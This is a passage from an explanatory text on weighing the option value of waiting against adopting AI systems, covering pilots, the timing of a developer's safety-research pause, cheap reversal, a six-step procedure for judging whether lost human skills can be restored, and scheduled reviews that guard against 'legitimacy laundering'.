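Some facts about a system can be learned only by using it. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) models companies that can deploy an AI system, run a limited pilot or wait, and notes that a company learns nothing by waiting about how the system would work in its own organisation. If the agency tried the system in a tenth of its offices and could end the trial free of charge, it would expect 1 from the trial and 5 from the later decision, or 6 in total before setup costs. However, a pilot reveals little about harm that appears only after officials everywhere have lost the ability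 to decide claims themselves.

Later economists found that the theory holds less generally when people choose how much to adopt rather than whether to adopt. If they can reverse part of a small step at a cost, expecting better information may even justify a larger first step.

The size of the effect also varies. The OECD chapter cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified more conservation, but mattered much less than correctly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, by contrast, giving up the chance to learn for another year accounted for more than three-quarters of what people would pay.

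### What caution costs

Caution also means forgoing benefits, which the calculation partly takes into account. If the agency's system saved more than $15 million in the first five years, instead of $10 million, adopting it permanently would be better than waiting, despite the risk.

The objection is stronger when the forgone benefits cannot be recovered. If an AI system would find tumours that doctors miss, some patients will die while a hospital waits for better evidence before using it. In such cases, as in Sunstein's example of climate policy, no choice keeps every option open, so waiting to learn more is not automatically cautious.

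It can even be unclear which choice counts as waiting. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) considers an AI developer that will pause once for extra safety research and must decide when. An early pause protects more of the models that follow, but its findings may no longer apply to the later ones. A later pause may make the research more productive, since stronger models can help with it, but leaves the developer less protected in the meantime. If the research is equally productive at any time and its findings stay valid, pausing early is best. Postponing can be better only if stronger models make the research more productive and earlier findings would have gone out of date, and even then the added danger may outweigh the gain.

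An organisation can often avoid the choice between adopting and waiting by paying to keep reversal cheap. If retaining trained officials reduced the agency's removal cost from $30 million to $10 million, adopting now would be worth $10 million minus the cost of retaining them. This would be better than waiting if the officials cost less than $5 million and the agency would actually use them.

### A procedure and dates for review

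An assessor can apply all this in six steps.

1. Describe the loss by naming the function, the people who lost it, the baseline, the possible restorers and the period.
2. Record the evidence on each of the four criteria, and write "not enough data" where that is the truth.
3. Look for an obstacle that would defeat every attempt, such as a hostile government or a skill that nobody could tell they had recovered.
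4. List the serious attempts so far, including failures, and check whether they are becoming rarer. Compare them with attempts to reverse similar losses, chosen without regard to how those turned out.
5. Estimate the chance of restoration within the period as a range. Call the loss practically irreversible only if the whole range is at or below 10 per cent.
6. Decide separately what to do, from the costs of giving up too early and too late. Do not let a party that could restore the loss cite its own unwillingness as a reason to stop.

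The first review should come before the earliest deadline for action. For the profession whose last ten experts were about to retire, training had to start within five years, so if arranging the money takes two years, the review has to happen within three. Events such as a change of government, the failure of an AI supplier or the departure of a key teacher should also trigger a review. Even a loss judged practically irreversible should be reviewed every ten years or so, because an obstacle can disappear suddenly, as Poland's did in 1918.

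Reviews can do harm if people treat them as a substitute for action. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* describes "legitimacy laundering", in which an institution keeps a public register of objections to its AI decisions, appears to take them seriously, and gains the credibility to delegate more. Missing or failing a review should therefore have consequences. For example, the agency could lose permission to use its AI system if it missed the review, or if the review found too few officials who could still decide claims without the system.
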